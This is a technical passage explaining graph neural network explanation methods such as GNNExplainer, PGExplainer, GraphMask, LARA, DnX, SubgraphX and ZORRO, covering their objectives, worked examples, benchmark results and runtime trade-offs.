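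### GNNExplainer's objective

Ying and colleagues look for the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\, X = X_S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $G_S$ may not exceed a set size $K_M$. The trained network is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is the same for every subgraph. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the second term, the conditional entropy:

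$$H(Y \mid G_S, X_S) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid G_S, X_S)\,\log P(c \mid G_S, X_S)$$

where $P(c \mid G_S, X_S)$ is the probability that the network gives class $c$ when it receives only the subgraph.

Entropy is low whenever the network assigns a high probability to one class, even if that is not the class it originally predicted. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to "mutagenic" for the full graph, but 0.99 to "not mutagenic" for a subgraph. The entropy falls from 0.88 bits to 0.08, so the subgraph scores very well although it reverses the prediction. To explain why the network predicted a particular class, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with $-\log P(\hat{y} \mid G_S, X_S)$, where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. This loss is low only if the network assigns that class a high probability given the subgraph.

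### From subsets to a soft mask

Searching all subgraphs takes exponential time, so GNNExplainer treats the subgraph as random, with each edge present independently with its own probability. The aim is to find the probabilities that minimise the average entropy, $\mathbb{E}[H(Y \mid G_S)]$. Estimating that average would still take many forward passes, so Ying and colleagues replace it with the entropy given a single average graph, $H(Y \mid \mathbb{E}[G_S])$, in which each edge's weight is its probability. Evaluating this takes one forward pass.

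Ying and colleagues justify the replacement by Jensen's inequality, assuming that the entropy is a convex function of the edge weights, but they acknowledge that this assumption fails for neural networks. Even if it held, the inequality would make the new objective a lower bound on the average entropy, not the upper bound they describe, and a small lower bound doesn't guarantee a small average. Support for the method comes instead from their observation that the optimisation often finds good explanations in practice.

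The average output over random graphs can differ from the output on the average graph. Suppose a network with a ReLU activation outputs $\max(0,\, m_1 + m_2 - 1)$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the weights of two edges. The output is 1 if both edges are present and 0 otherwise. If each edge is independently present half of the time, the average output is 0.25, but the average graph, with both weights at 0.5, gives an output of 0. For weights slightly below 0.5 the gradient is also zero, so it gives no indication that the edges matter.

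In its final form, GNNExplainer minimises

$$\min_{M}\; -\log P_\Phi\big(\hat{y} \mid A_c \odot \sigma(M),\, X_c\big)$$

where $A_c$ and $X_c$ are the adjacency and feature matrices of the computation graph and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each entry of $M$, which can be any number, into a weight between 0 and 1.

### Penalties, features and the final threshold

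Without further terms, this loss gives little reason to leave anything out. GNNExplainer adds a size penalty, proportional to the sum of the mask, and an entropy penalty for each edge weight $m$:

$$-m \log m - (1-m)\log(1-m)$$

The entropy penalty is largest at a weight of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes weights towards the extremes.

A second mask, $F$, selects features. Multiplying features by the mask would overlook a feature whose important value happens to be zero, since masking it would change nothing. GNNExplainer therefore replaces masked features with values $Z$ drawn at random from the data:

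$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

A feature with $F = 1$ keeps its value, and one with $F = 0$ takes the random value.

GNNExplainer optimizes a soft mask for 100 to 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, and then turns the mask into a subgraph. It finds the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of size at least $K_M$, drops the edges below that threshold, and keeps the connected piece that contains the target node or, in graph classification, the largest connected piece.

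Ying and colleagues argue that the optimisation itself favours connected explanations, because an edge with no path to the target can't affect the prediction. But every edge has a path to the target while the weights are still soft, and thresholding them afterwards can remove the middle of a path and leave its far end. The argument doesn't apply to graph classification, because the readout pools every node, and Yuan and colleagues found unconnected edges in GNNExplainer's explanations of molecules.

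### A local optimum in the three-edge example

In the three-edge example, a soft mask gives the score a natural formula. Information from $c$ passes along c→a and a→t, so it is multiplied by both weights. With a size penalty of 0.25 per edge, the quantity to maximise is

$$0.1 + 0.6\,m_{ca}m_{at} + 0.2\,m_{bt} - 0.25\,(m_{ca} + m_{at} + m_{bt})$$

The best answer keeps c→a and a→t and drops b→t, for a value of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Keeping all three edges gives 0.15, and keeping none gives 0.1.

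Gradient ascent doesn't always find this answer. The gradient for $m_{ca}$ is $0.6\,m_{at} - 0.25$, and the gradient for $m_{at}$ is $0.6\,m_{ca} - 0.25$. If the two weights start equal, they rise only if they start above 0.25/0.6, or about 0.42. They climb to 1 from 0.45, but from 0.40 they shrink to zero, because each weight's decrease lowers the other's gradient. The empty mask is a local optimum, since adding a little of either edge lowers the objective.

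The entropy penalty can make this worse because it pushes every weight below 0.5 further down. When the penalty's coefficient is 1, the starting value needed for success rises from 0.42 to 0.49.

Gradient ascent loses a joint effect more easily when more edges are involved. In the molecule from the discussion of LIME, the score rises by 1 if a ring of six bonds is complete and by 0.05 if some other bond is present. If all weights start at 0.5, the gradient for a ring bond is $0.5^5$, or 0.031, because the other five bonds are at half strength. With a size penalty of 0.04 per bond, gradient ascent removes the ring, whose gradients are below the penalty, and keeps the other bond, whose gradient of 0.05 is above it. The resulting mask has a value of 0.01, while the best mask keeps all seven bonds and has a value of 0.77. A trained network's score would probably rise somewhat for a partial ring,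 which would make this failure less likely.

Ying and colleagues used a size penalty of only 0.005, small enough to avoid both failures. But with this penalty, the best mask in the three-edge example also includes b→t, so the explanation is small mainly because of the final threshold.

### Results on planted motifs

The original tests of GNNExplainer used BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and two similar synthetic graphs with planted motifs. Its edge rankings were compared with those from a gradient method and from the attention weights of a separately trained network. They were 17.1 per cent more accurate on average, and up to 43.0 per cent more accurate on Tree-Grid, whose motifs are three-by-three grids of nodes.

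These results helped establish the method, but later comparisons are less favourable. Kasanishi and colleagues found more of the house edges with plain gradients than with GNNExplainer. In the GNNShap tests on Cora, GNNExplainer's Fidelity+ was less than a third of the score for gradients.

Akkas notes that the GNNExplainer implementation in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library, masks the full graph instead of the computation graph, which adds time unless the user extracts the neighbourhood first. GNNExplainer also requires the network to accept edge weights. The library didn't support them for the graph isomorphism network when Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues ran their comparison in *Distill n' Explain* (2023), so they had to leave GNNExplainer and PGExplainer out for that network.

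### Masks that change the prediction

A counterfactual explainer can learn a mask in the same way, but to change the prediction instead of preserving it. CF-GNNExplainer, by Lucic and colleagues, starts from the full graph and learns which edges to delete until the predicted class changes, with a penalty on the number of deletions.

Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei (2025), in *COMBINEX*, extend this to node features. Their loss has three terms:

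$$\mathcal{L} = \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{CE} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_E + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_X$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the target class. The switch $\eta$ turns this term off once the predicted class has changed, after which the method only minimises the size of the change. $\mathcal{L}_E$ measures how much the edges have changed. $\mathcal{L}_X$ measures how much the features have changed, using the squared change for continuous features and the absolute change for discrete ones. A larger $\alpha$ penalises feature changes more heavily and so favours deleting edges.

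Giorgi and colleagues report that COMBINEX beats earlier counterfactual explainers on real datasets in validity (how often the class changes), fidelity and sparsity. Changing features helps most obviously when no deletion can flip the prediction, for example because a node's own features determine its class.

Rounding a soft mask is riskier here than for sufficient explanations. In the three-edge example, a prediction is positive if the score is at least 0.5, and deleting either c→a or a→t flips it. If gradient descent lowers the weights of these two edges together and leaves b→t unchanged, the score of the weighted graph drops below 0.5 when both weights reach 0.58. Rounding them then restores the full graph, which still scores 0.9. If the descent continues until both weights are below 0.5, rounding deletes both edges, one more than necessary. Small differences between the starting weights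 help, because they grow during the descent until one weight falls well before the other. COMBINEX uses the soft values to compute gradients and builds its final explanations from the rounded ones.

### PGExplainer's edge scorer

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, replaced the separate masks with one small neural network, which scores every edge of every graph. For a node $v$, the score of the edge between $i$ and $j$ is

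$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i;\, z_j;\, z_v]\big)$$

where $z$ is the vector that the GNN computes for a node in its last layer before classification, and the square brackets join the three vectors into one. Including $z_v$ lets the same edge matter for one node's prediction and not for another's. In graph classification there is no target node, so the scorer receives only $z_i$ and $z_j$.

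The score sets the probability of keeping the edge, $e^{\omega}/(1+e^{\omega})$. Training would ideally draw random subgraphs with these probabilities and adjust the scorer so that the GNN still predicts the original class. But a draw that is either 0 or 1 has no useful gradient. PGExplainer instead draws a number $\epsilon$ evenly between 0 and 1 and computes a soft weight:

$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

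All the randomness is now in $\epsilon$, which doesn't depend on the scorer, so the gradient can pass through $\omega_{ij}$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights are to 0 or 1. As $\tau$ approaches zero, each weight becomes a random draw of either 0 or 1.

The temperatures that worked best were far from zero, with Luo and colleagues lowering $\tau$ from 5 to 2 during training. For an edge with $\omega = 2$, a binary draw would keep the edge 88 per cent of the time, but at $\tau = 2$, 80 per cent of the draws give a weight between 0.48 and 0.89. The scorer therefore learns almost entirely from weighted graphs, as GNNExplainer does, and the GNN may respond to them differently than to ordinary graphs.

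Luo and colleagues report that PGExplainer improves AUC over the best earlier method by up to 13.0 per cent in node classification and up to 24.7 per cent in graph classification. It was also up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, but this figure excludes training time. They defend the omission by showing that the scorer performs fairly well after training on only a few predictions. They trained it on between 1 and 30, and both accuracy and consistency improved as the number increased.

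The molecular result depends on which molecules were tested. Luo and colleagues treated NH₂ and NO₂ as the correct explanations and tested only mutagenic molecules. Lin, Lan and Li (2021), in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, object that this evaluation filters out molecules without either group, so it can't show how PGExplainer handles them. When Chen, Ni and colleagues later retested PGExplainer on MUTAG, it did little better than guessing.

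### GraphMask and hindsight bias

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, argue that sharing one scorer makes explanations more faithful as well as faster. Their method, GraphMask, decides separately in each layer $k$ whether to keep the message from $u$ to $v$:

$$\tilde{m}_{uv}^{(k)} = z_{uv}^{(k)}\, m_{uv}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{uv}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

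The gate $z$ is 1 when GraphMask keeps a message and 0 when it removes one. GraphMask replaces a removed message with $b^{(k)}$, a value it learns for each layer, rather than with zero. This keeps the number of incoming messages unchanged, because a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when most of their messages are removed.

A small neural network computes each gate from the two nodes' vectors and the message, without using later layers or the final prediction. Training minimises the number of open gates while keeping the output within a set distance of the original. The gates come from a distribution that can produce exact zeros, so a closed gate blocks the message completely.

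Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested the method on star-shaped graphs with 6 to 12 coloured edges. Given two colours, the GNN had to predict whether the graph had more edges of the first colour than of the second, and it learned to do this perfectly. The task requires counting both colours, so they took all edges of those two colours as the correct explanation.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
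| Exhaustive search for the smallest subset | 100.0 | 16.7 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each prediction | 96.7 | 26.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 |
| GraphMask, amortised | 98.8 | 100.0 |

If the first colour is in the majority, one edge of that colour is enough to reproduce the answer, because one is more than none. Otherwise, the empty graph is enough. A method that optimises each explanation separately finds these shortcuts, a problem Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias. The shared gates can't use them, because the gate for each edge has to be computed without access to the answer.

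However, the single edge is correct by the definition of a sufficient explanation given at the start, because it is the smallest subgraph that gives the same class. GNNExplainer's low recall here shows that a smallest sufficient subgraph can poorly describe how the network works, not that the optimisation failed.

The same difference appeared in a question-answering model with three GNN layers. GraphMask kept 27 per cent of the edges, most of them in the first layer, and accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues fitted the gates to each prediction separately, only 0.4 per cent of the kept edges were in the first layer and 91 per cent were in the last. GNNExplainer gave the first layer 4.3 per cent of its total importance. Yet switching off the first layer lowered accuracy by 26 per cent, while switching off the last lowered it by only 7 per cent. This is stronger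 evidence than the coloured edges because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of the right explanation.

### Learning to predict the effect of removals

PGExplainer and GraphMask need the GNN's gradients during training and its internal vectors for every explanation. An explainer can avoid both by measuring the effects of removals and then learning to predict those effects.

Gem, the method of Lin and colleagues, deletes each edge in turn and records how much the GNN's error increases:

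$$\Delta_e = \mathcal{L}\big(y,\, f(G \setminus e)\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(y,\, f(G)\big)$$

Gem keeps the edges whose removal most increases the GNN's loss, subject to rules that suit the data, such as requiring the selected edges in a molecule to be connected. A second GNN then learns to turn a computation graph into this selection. Once trained, the second GNN needs neither the original GNN's internals nor its outputs. Lin and colleagues report explanations up to 30 per cent more accurate than those of earlier methods, and up to 110 times faster.

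Because Gem deletes edges one at a time, it learns to treat two interchangeable edges as unimportant. Another problem is that $y$ is the true label, not the predicted one. When the GNN misclassifies a graph, the edges with the largest $\Delta_e$ are those that supported the true class, so they can't explain why the GNN predicted a different class.

Rong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient GNN Explanation via Learning Removal-based Attribution*, remove random groups of nodes instead. Their method is LARA, and a journal version appeared in *ACM Transactions on Knowledge Discovery from Data* in 2025. For a target node $i$, the importance of node $j$ is

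$$\phi_{j \to i} = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni j}\big[f(G_S) - f(G_{N \setminus S})\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of nodes that can affect the target, including the target itself, and $S$ is a random subset of $N$ that contains $j$. Each sample compares the output for $S$ with the output for all the nodes outside it.

This measure equals the Banzhaf value, which LIME's equally weighted fit also estimates, although the paper presents the measure as new. The sets $S$ are all the coalitions that contain $j$, and their complements are all the coalitions that don't, so the formula gives the average output with $j$ minus the average output without it. When either of two interchangeable parts is enough on its own to add 0.6, the formula gives each part 0.3, whereas single deletions give each zero. But like LIME's fit, it gives very little credit to parts that matter only as a large group, such as the ring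 of six bonds.

LARA's explainer is a GNN that computes two vectors for each node, $p$ for its role as a source of influence and $t$ for its role as a target. The predicted importance is their inner product:

$$\hat{\phi}_{j \to i} = \langle p_j,\, t_i \rangle$$

With separate vectors, $j$ can matter to $i$ without $i$ mattering equally to $j$. A version with one vector per node had lower Fidelity+ and higher Fidelity- on all four datasets tested. Computing the exact targets would take exponential time, so LARA estimates them with a running average of random samples, which is inaccurate when the explainer starts training and improves as it trains.

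The largest test used ogbn-arxiv, a citation network with more than 160,000 papers and a million citations.

| Nodes explained | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | LARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 s | 5.6 s | 0.5 s |
| 10,000 | 1,186 s | 490 s | 40 s |
| 100,000 | 12,101 s | 3,535 s | 417 s |

The paper's abstract gives a 3.5-fold speed-up over the best competitor on this dataset. The measured rates were 238 explanations per second for LARA and 78 for OrphicX, another amortised explainer. That is a 3.1-fold speed-up, which matches the figure in the journal version. These rates cover only the explanation step, not training.

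Rong and colleagues also found that their method had higher fidelity than its competitors on most of their six datasets, with the clearest advantage on ogbn-arxiv. They attribute this to the training target. On small graphs, a mask's mutual information with the prediction was roughly in line with its fidelity, but less so as the number of neighbours grew. Some of their Fidelity+ scores are above 2, which is impossible for differences in probability, so these scores can't be compared with those in other papers.

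### Distill n' Explain

Pereira and colleagues simplify the network instead of the search. Their method, DnX, trains a linear surrogate to imitate the GNN's predictions on all nodes, using only the GNN's outputs. The surrogate is a simple graph convolution:

$$\hat{Y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\tilde{A}^L X \Theta\big)$$

where $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with self-loops and the GCN's degree weights, and $\Theta$ contains the learned parameters. Unlike LIME, which fits a new surrogate around each prediction, DnX uses the same one for all of them.

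Before the softmax, the surrogate's output for node $i$ is a sum with one term, $\tilde{A}^L_{ij} X_j \Theta$, for each node $j$. DnX finds the node weights that best reproduce this sum. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, since otherwise giving every node a weight of 1 would reproduce it exactly. This problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local optimum as GNNExplainer can. A faster version, FastDnX, scores each node $j$ by how far its term points in the direction of the sum.

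Training the surrogate took 3 to 32 seconds per dataset. FastDnX was up to 65,000 times faster than GNNExplainer, even when each explanation's time included a share of the training time.

How accurately the explanations describe the original GNN depends on how well the surrogate imitates it. Pereira and colleagues prove that an explanation's error for the GNN is at most its error bound for the surrogate plus $2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the largest difference between the two networks' outputs. The proof requires the networks to agree this closely on perturbed and masked graphs too, but training compares them only on the original graph. A linear surrogate also can't represent a joint effect between nodes, because each node's term doesn't depend on the other nodes' features.

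In the tests, FastDnX identified the correct nodes well even when its surrogate imitated the GCN poorly. On BA-Community, which joins two graphs with planted houses, the surrogate matched only 86.6 per cent of the GCN's predictions, yet FastDnX found 95.4 per cent of the correct nodes, compared with 64.7 for GNNExplainer and 70.6 for PGExplainer. The test only required telling house nodes from the rest, which the surrogate could do even though it confused different positions within the houses.

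Pereira and colleagues then tried an "explainer" that ignores the GNN and ranks nodes by their entry in $\tilde{A}^3$, which measures how strongly three steps along the edges connect them to the target. It found between 90.4 and 99.9 per cent of the correct nodes on the six synthetic datasets, and they note that it would rank first among the methods they tested on the GCN. High accuracy on these datasets, including in the original GNNExplainer and PGExplainer tests, is therefore weak evidence that a method explains the network.

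The results were less one-sided for fidelity, which does depend on the network. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, keeping only the explanation from DnX, FastDnX or GNNExplainer changed the GNN's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. DnX also isn't suited to graph classification without changes, because simple linear models perform much worse than other GNNs on that task.

### When training pays off

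An amortised explainer is worth training if the time it saves on each explanation eventually exceeds the training time. In the timings by Yuan and colleagues, GNNExplainer took 16.2 seconds per graph, while PGExplainer took 362 seconds to train and 0.02 seconds per graph. The break-even point is

$$\frac{362}{16.2 - 0.02} = 22.4$$

so PGExplainer takes less total time from the 23rd graph on. The two had almost the same Fidelity+, 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer, so the choice between them was mainly one of time.

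Other measurements give very different answers:

| Dataset | PGExplainer training (s) | GNNExplainer, each (s) | Predictions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 362 | 16.2 | 23 |
| Cora | 22.5 | 0.96 | 24 |
| MUTAG | 186 | 1.29 | 151 |
| BA-3Motif | 112 | 0.52 | 227 |
| VG-5 | 286 | 0.57 | 608 |
| Mutagenicity | 977 | 1.44 | 693 |
| MNIST | 1,154 | 0.73 | 1,633 |

The times for the molecule dataset BBBP come from Yuan and colleagues, those for Cora from Akkas, and those for Mutagenicity from Lu and colleagues. The times in the other four rows come from *Rethinking Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Non-parametric Subgraph Matching* (2023). That paper also lists a training phase for GNNExplainer, but the table omits it because Ying and colleagues describe the method without one.

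Much of the variation comes from settings and hardware. Molecules average about 30 atoms in Mutagenicity and 25 in the BBBP sample, yet GNNExplainer took 11 times longer on BBBP. The figure of 23 graphs is therefore near the low end, and anyone choosing between the methods would do better to time both on their own data.

*PAGE* (2024), which introduces another amortised explainer, compares total times on Mutagenicity. GNNExplainer took 534 seconds for the whole test, PGExplainer 341 and PAGE 78, including training. Gem took 24, but the paper notes that this omits the time to delete every edge and build Gem's training targets.

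### New graphs, new networks and repeated runs

GNNExplainer adjusts its mask to each graph, whereas an amortised explainer such as PGExplainer applies what it learned from its training graphs. Suppose PGExplainer is trained on molecules that the GNN classifies as mutagenic because of NO₂, and then has to explain one that the GNN classifies as mutagenic because of another group. Its scorer was not trained to rate that group highly, and it isn't adjusted to the new molecule, which could correct the error. Lu and colleagues found that PGExplainer performed less consistently across datasets than methods without a training phase, even though it was retrained for each dataset. A scorer applied to an unfamiliar kind of graph without retraining could do worse still.

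A user can catch some of these failures by running the GNN on the explanation alone and comparing the output with the original prediction, which takes one extra forward pass. If the class changes, the user can run GNNExplainer on that graph. ReFine, a method by Wang and colleagues, combines the two approaches by training a shared explainer and then fine-tuning it on each prediction.

Any change to the GNN also makes an amortised explainer out of date. PGExplainer's scorer takes the GNN's internal vectors as input, and retraining changes what those vectors mean, so its scores may become meaningless. Gem and LARA can still run, but their explanations reflect the old network. The break-even count therefore restarts with each new version. If a team retrains its GNN every week and explains ten predictions a week, the BBBP times imply that GNNExplainer would take 162 seconds a week and PGExplainer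 362.

Repeated runs can give different explanations of the same prediction because the masks start from random values or the training samples random graphs. Over ten runs by Pereira and colleagues with the same GCN, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9 percentage points for both PGExplainer on BA-Grids and GNNExplainer on Tree-Cycles. For PGM-Explainer, which doesn't use gradients, it never exceeded 2 points with that network. FastDnX always gives the same result for a given surrogate, but these figures don't include the variation from training a new surrogate.

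Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained GraphMask with five random seeds and compared which messages each run kept. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.65 for the question-answering model and 0.74 and 0.79 for two models that label the roles of words in a sentence. Most of the selection was stable, but a borderline edge could appear in one run's explanation and not in another's.

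## Searching for the best connected subgraph

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score each edge separately and keep the edges with the highest scores. These edges may not be connected, or even useful together. Suppose a molecule has two NO₂ groups with two bonds each, and either complete group raises the network's score by 0.6. By symmetry, all four bonds have the same Shapley value, 0.15. An explainer that keeps two bonds may therefore return one from each group, and that pair alone adds nothing to the score.

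Yuan and colleagues concluded that an explainer should score whole subgraphs. Their method, SubgraphX, looks for

$$G^* = \arg\max_{|G_i| \le N_{\min}} \mathrm{Score}(f, G, G_i)$$

where $G_i$ is a connected subgraph of $G$ and $N_{\min}$ is the largest number of nodes allowed. They require connected subgraphs because they consider scattered nodes hard for people to understand, so this condition is about readability, not about how the network works.

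### The search tree

SubgraphX arranges the connected subgraphs in a tree. The root is the whole graph or, if the prediction is for a single node, that node's computation graph. Each branch deletes one node, and a path ends at a leaf when at most $N_{\min}$ nodes remain.

The tree is usually too large to explore completely, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from programs that play Go. It walks from the root to a leaf 20 times and uses the results of earlier walks to guide later ones. At each subgraph, it scores the possible children and moves to the child $j$ with the largest value of

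$$Q_j + \lambda R_j\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k C_k}}{1 + C_j}$$

Here $C_j$ is the number of earlier walks that went through child $j$, $Q_j$ is the average score of the leaves they reached, and $R_j$ is the child's own score. The first term is larger for branches that have led to high-scoring leaves, and the second is larger for children that score well themselves but have had few visits.

For example, let $\lambda = 10$, the value Yuan and colleagues used for most models. Child A has had three visits, with an average leaf score of 0.4, and its own score is 0.3. Child B has had no visits, and its own score is 0.1. The rule gives 0.4 + 1.30 = 1.70 for A and 0 + 1.73 = 1.73 for B, so the next walk goes to B. If that walk ends at a leaf with a score of 0.1, B's total drops to 1.1 and A's rises to 1.9, so the search returns to A.

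With $\lambda = 10$ and only 20 walks, the children's own scores affect the search at least as much as the leaf scores do, because the second term remains large. A child with a score of 0.3 that has received 10 of 20 visits still gets 1.22 from that term, while an average leaf score can't exceed 1. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, expect later walks to concentrate on branches with good leaves.

The explanation is the leaf with the highest score. Each walk ends at one leaf, so SubgraphX chooses from at most 20 finished candidates.

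### Scoring a whole subgraph

The score is a Shapley value in which the whole subgraph counts as one player and each node outside it is a separate player. The same calculation works on the three-edge example, with edges instead of nodes. If c→a and a→t form one player, they add 0.6 whether they join before or after b→t, so their score is 0.6. If c→a and b→t form one player, they add 0.2 when they join before a→t and 0.8 when they join after it, which averages to 0.5. The pair a→t and b→t also scores 0.5, so the best pair is the path from $c$ to $t$.

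The score alone doesn't solve the problem of the two NO₂ groups. A complete group scores 0.4, because it adds 0.6 unless the other group is already complete. But a pair with one bond from each group also scores 0.4, because it completes a group whenever at least one of the other two bonds is already present. The mixed pair is excluded only because the subgraph must be connected.

Yuan and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the network's prediction for the subgraph alone. In their MUTAG examples, this version found the important structures but included several extra edges.

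An exact Shapley score would take too long. If the subgraph has 10 of a molecule's 25 atoms, the other 15 form 32,768 coalitions, and each needs one pass with the subgraph and one without it. SubgraphX makes two approximations:

- **Nearby players only.** For a network with $L$ layers, the other players are just the nodes within $L$ steps of the subgraph. More distant nodes always have their features set to zero. This ignores some joint effects, because two nodes up to $2L$ steps apart can both send information to a node between them, and in graph classification the readout combines all nodes.
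- **Random coalitions.** SubgraphX draws 100 coalitions and averages the difference that the subgraph makes to the output. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average is typically off by 0.03, so the search can't reliably distinguish children whose scores are closer than that.

### Counting the forward passes

With 100 samples and two passes per sample, scoring one subgraph takes 200 passes. SubgraphX considers up to 12 deletions at each step, so one expansion takes up to 2,400 passes. A walk that reduces a molecule from 25 atoms to 15, one atom at a time, has ten expansions and takes up to 24,000 passes. Twenty such walks would take up to 480,000, although an implementation can avoid many of these by reusing the scores of subgraphs it has already visited.

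Yuan and colleagues timed the method on 50 molecules from BBBP, with 25 atoms on average. The fidelity in the table is Fidelity+.

| Method | Seconds per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all coalitions of nearby nodes | more than 36,000 | not available |
| Tree search, sampled coalitions of all nodes | 865 | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX | 78 | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 16 | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02, plus 362 for training | 0.18 |

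Sampling makes the method feasible, since evaluating every coalition took over ten hours. The benefit of restricting the players to nearby nodes is less clear. Yuan and colleagues credit this approximation with an 11-fold speed-up, from 865 seconds to 78, but the unrestricted version used 1,000 samples per score and SubgraphX used 100, which accounts for nearly all of the gain. They argue that drawing from all the nodes requires more samples, but they don't report how the unrestricted version performs with 100.

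SubgraphX's fidelity was about three times that of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. (The reported figure is "300% higher", but 0.55 is 189 per cent higher than 0.19.) The test suits SubgraphX because it removes nodes by setting their features to zero, as SubgraphX does when it scores subgraphs. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score edges, so the test used the nodes at the ends of their chosen edges as their explanations. SubgraphX had the highest fidelity in five of the six combinations of dataset and network, and PGExplainer was slightly ahead on BA-Shapes.

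### Which nodes to delete first

Large graphs have more than 12 nodes that SubgraphX could delete, so it needs an order of preference. Yuan and colleagues compared two, again on 50 molecules from BBBP:

| Nodes considered for deletion | Seconds | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 with the lowest degrees | 107 | 0.661 |
| The 12 with the highest degrees | 22 | 0.610 |

Deleting a node with many neighbours often splits the graph, and SubgraphX then keeps only the largest piece. The search reaches a small subgraph in fewer steps but skips the subgraphs in between. If the important part lies in one of the smaller pieces, that branch of the search cannot recover it. Yuan and colleagues deleted low-degree nodes first for every model except the one for BA-Shapes, a single graph of 700 nodes.

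### Larger graphs and smaller explanations

SubgraphX becomes much slower as graphs grow. *Zorro* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) timed it on BA-Community, where the computation graphs have about 100 nodes and the correct explanation has five. A walk from there to five nodes, deleting one node at a time, would need 95 expansions, or up to 228,000 passes. The table compares the *Zorro* result with those of Yuan and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues.

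| Dataset | Approximate nodes | SubgraphX (s) | GNNExplainer (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 25 | 78 | 16 | 5 |
| Mutagenicity | 30 | 420 | 1.4 | 292 |
| BA-Community | 100 | 4,895 | 0.30 | 16,317 |

Hardware and settings differ between the rows, so the ratios are only a rough guide. Within the Mutagenicity dataset, the standard deviation of the times was 656 seconds, more than the average, which suggests that a few molecules took far longer than the rest.

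SubgraphX takes longest to find small explanations, which are the most useful to a reader, because it has to delete more nodes to reach them. The tree search in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) instead starts small and adds one node at a time, so smaller explanations take less time. On MUTAG, it was 1.9 times faster than SubgraphX for explanations of up to 12 edges and 3.9 times faster for up to 6. On BA-2motifs, the advantage grew from 11.6 times to 29.9 times.

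Verma and colleagues also score candidates differently, by combining Fidelity+ and Fidelity-, which takes two passes per candidate instead of 200. Their method's fidelity was higher than SubgraphX's on MUTAG and lower on BAMultiShapes, another synthetic dataset. On BA-2motifs, SubgraphX did better with 6 or 8 edges, and the new method did better with 10 or 12. The new method's wins are less informative than its losses because it maximises the same combined fidelity that these results measure.

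### How greedy growth misses a pair

A greedy search takes much less computation than a tree search because it never revisits a choice. It starts with an empty subgraph, adds whichever part improves the score most, and repeats. Choosing 6 edges from 159 this way takes 159 + 158 + … + 154 = 939 passes if scoring each candidate takes one pass.

In the three-edge example, adding one edge at a time misses the best pair. The empty graph scores 0.1. Adding b→t raises the score to 0.3, while adding c→a or a→t leaves it at 0.1, so the search takes b→t. Adding either remaining edge then leaves the score at 0.3. A search that stops when the score no longer improves returns b→t alone, and one that must return two edges returns b→t and one of the others. The best pair, c→a and a→t, scores 0.7, but neither edge raises the score until the other is present.

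Greedy deletion would find the pair. Removing b→t from the full graph lowers the score only to 0.7, while removing either other edge lowers it to 0.3, so the search deletes b→t first. But reducing 159 edges to 6 this way takes 12,699 passes.

A better score can also help. The Shapley value is 0.3 for a→t and 0.2 for b→t, so a search that grows outward from $t$ takes a→t first and then c→a. The advantage shrinks when more edges have to act together. If an effect requires six edges, for example, each gets only a sixth of the credit at the start. Each Shapley score also takes many passes, which removes much of the saving.

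### Greedy selection in ZORRO

ZORRO, the method of Funke and colleagues, greedily selects nodes and features. Its score is the probability that the predicted class stays the same when everything outside the explanation takes random values from the dataset:

$$\mathcal{F}(S) = \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathbb{1}\{\Phi(X) = \Phi(X \odot M_S + Z \odot (1 - M_S))\}\big]$$

where $M_S$ is 1 for the selected entries of the feature matrix and 0 elsewhere, and $Z$ contains the random values. Funke and colleagues prefer random values to zeros because zeros can keep the right class by accident. Across three citation networks and four types of GNN, setting every feature to zero preserved the predicted class for between 8 and 50 per cent of nodes.

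Finding the smallest explanation that reaches a given score is NP-hard, so ZORRO proceeds as follows:

1. It scores every node by itself with all features, and every feature by itself with all nodes, and takes the best.
2. It tries adding each of the ten highest-ranked remaining nodes and the ten highest-ranked remaining features, and keeps the best addition.
3. It repeats the second step until the score passes a threshold, such as 0.85 or 0.98.

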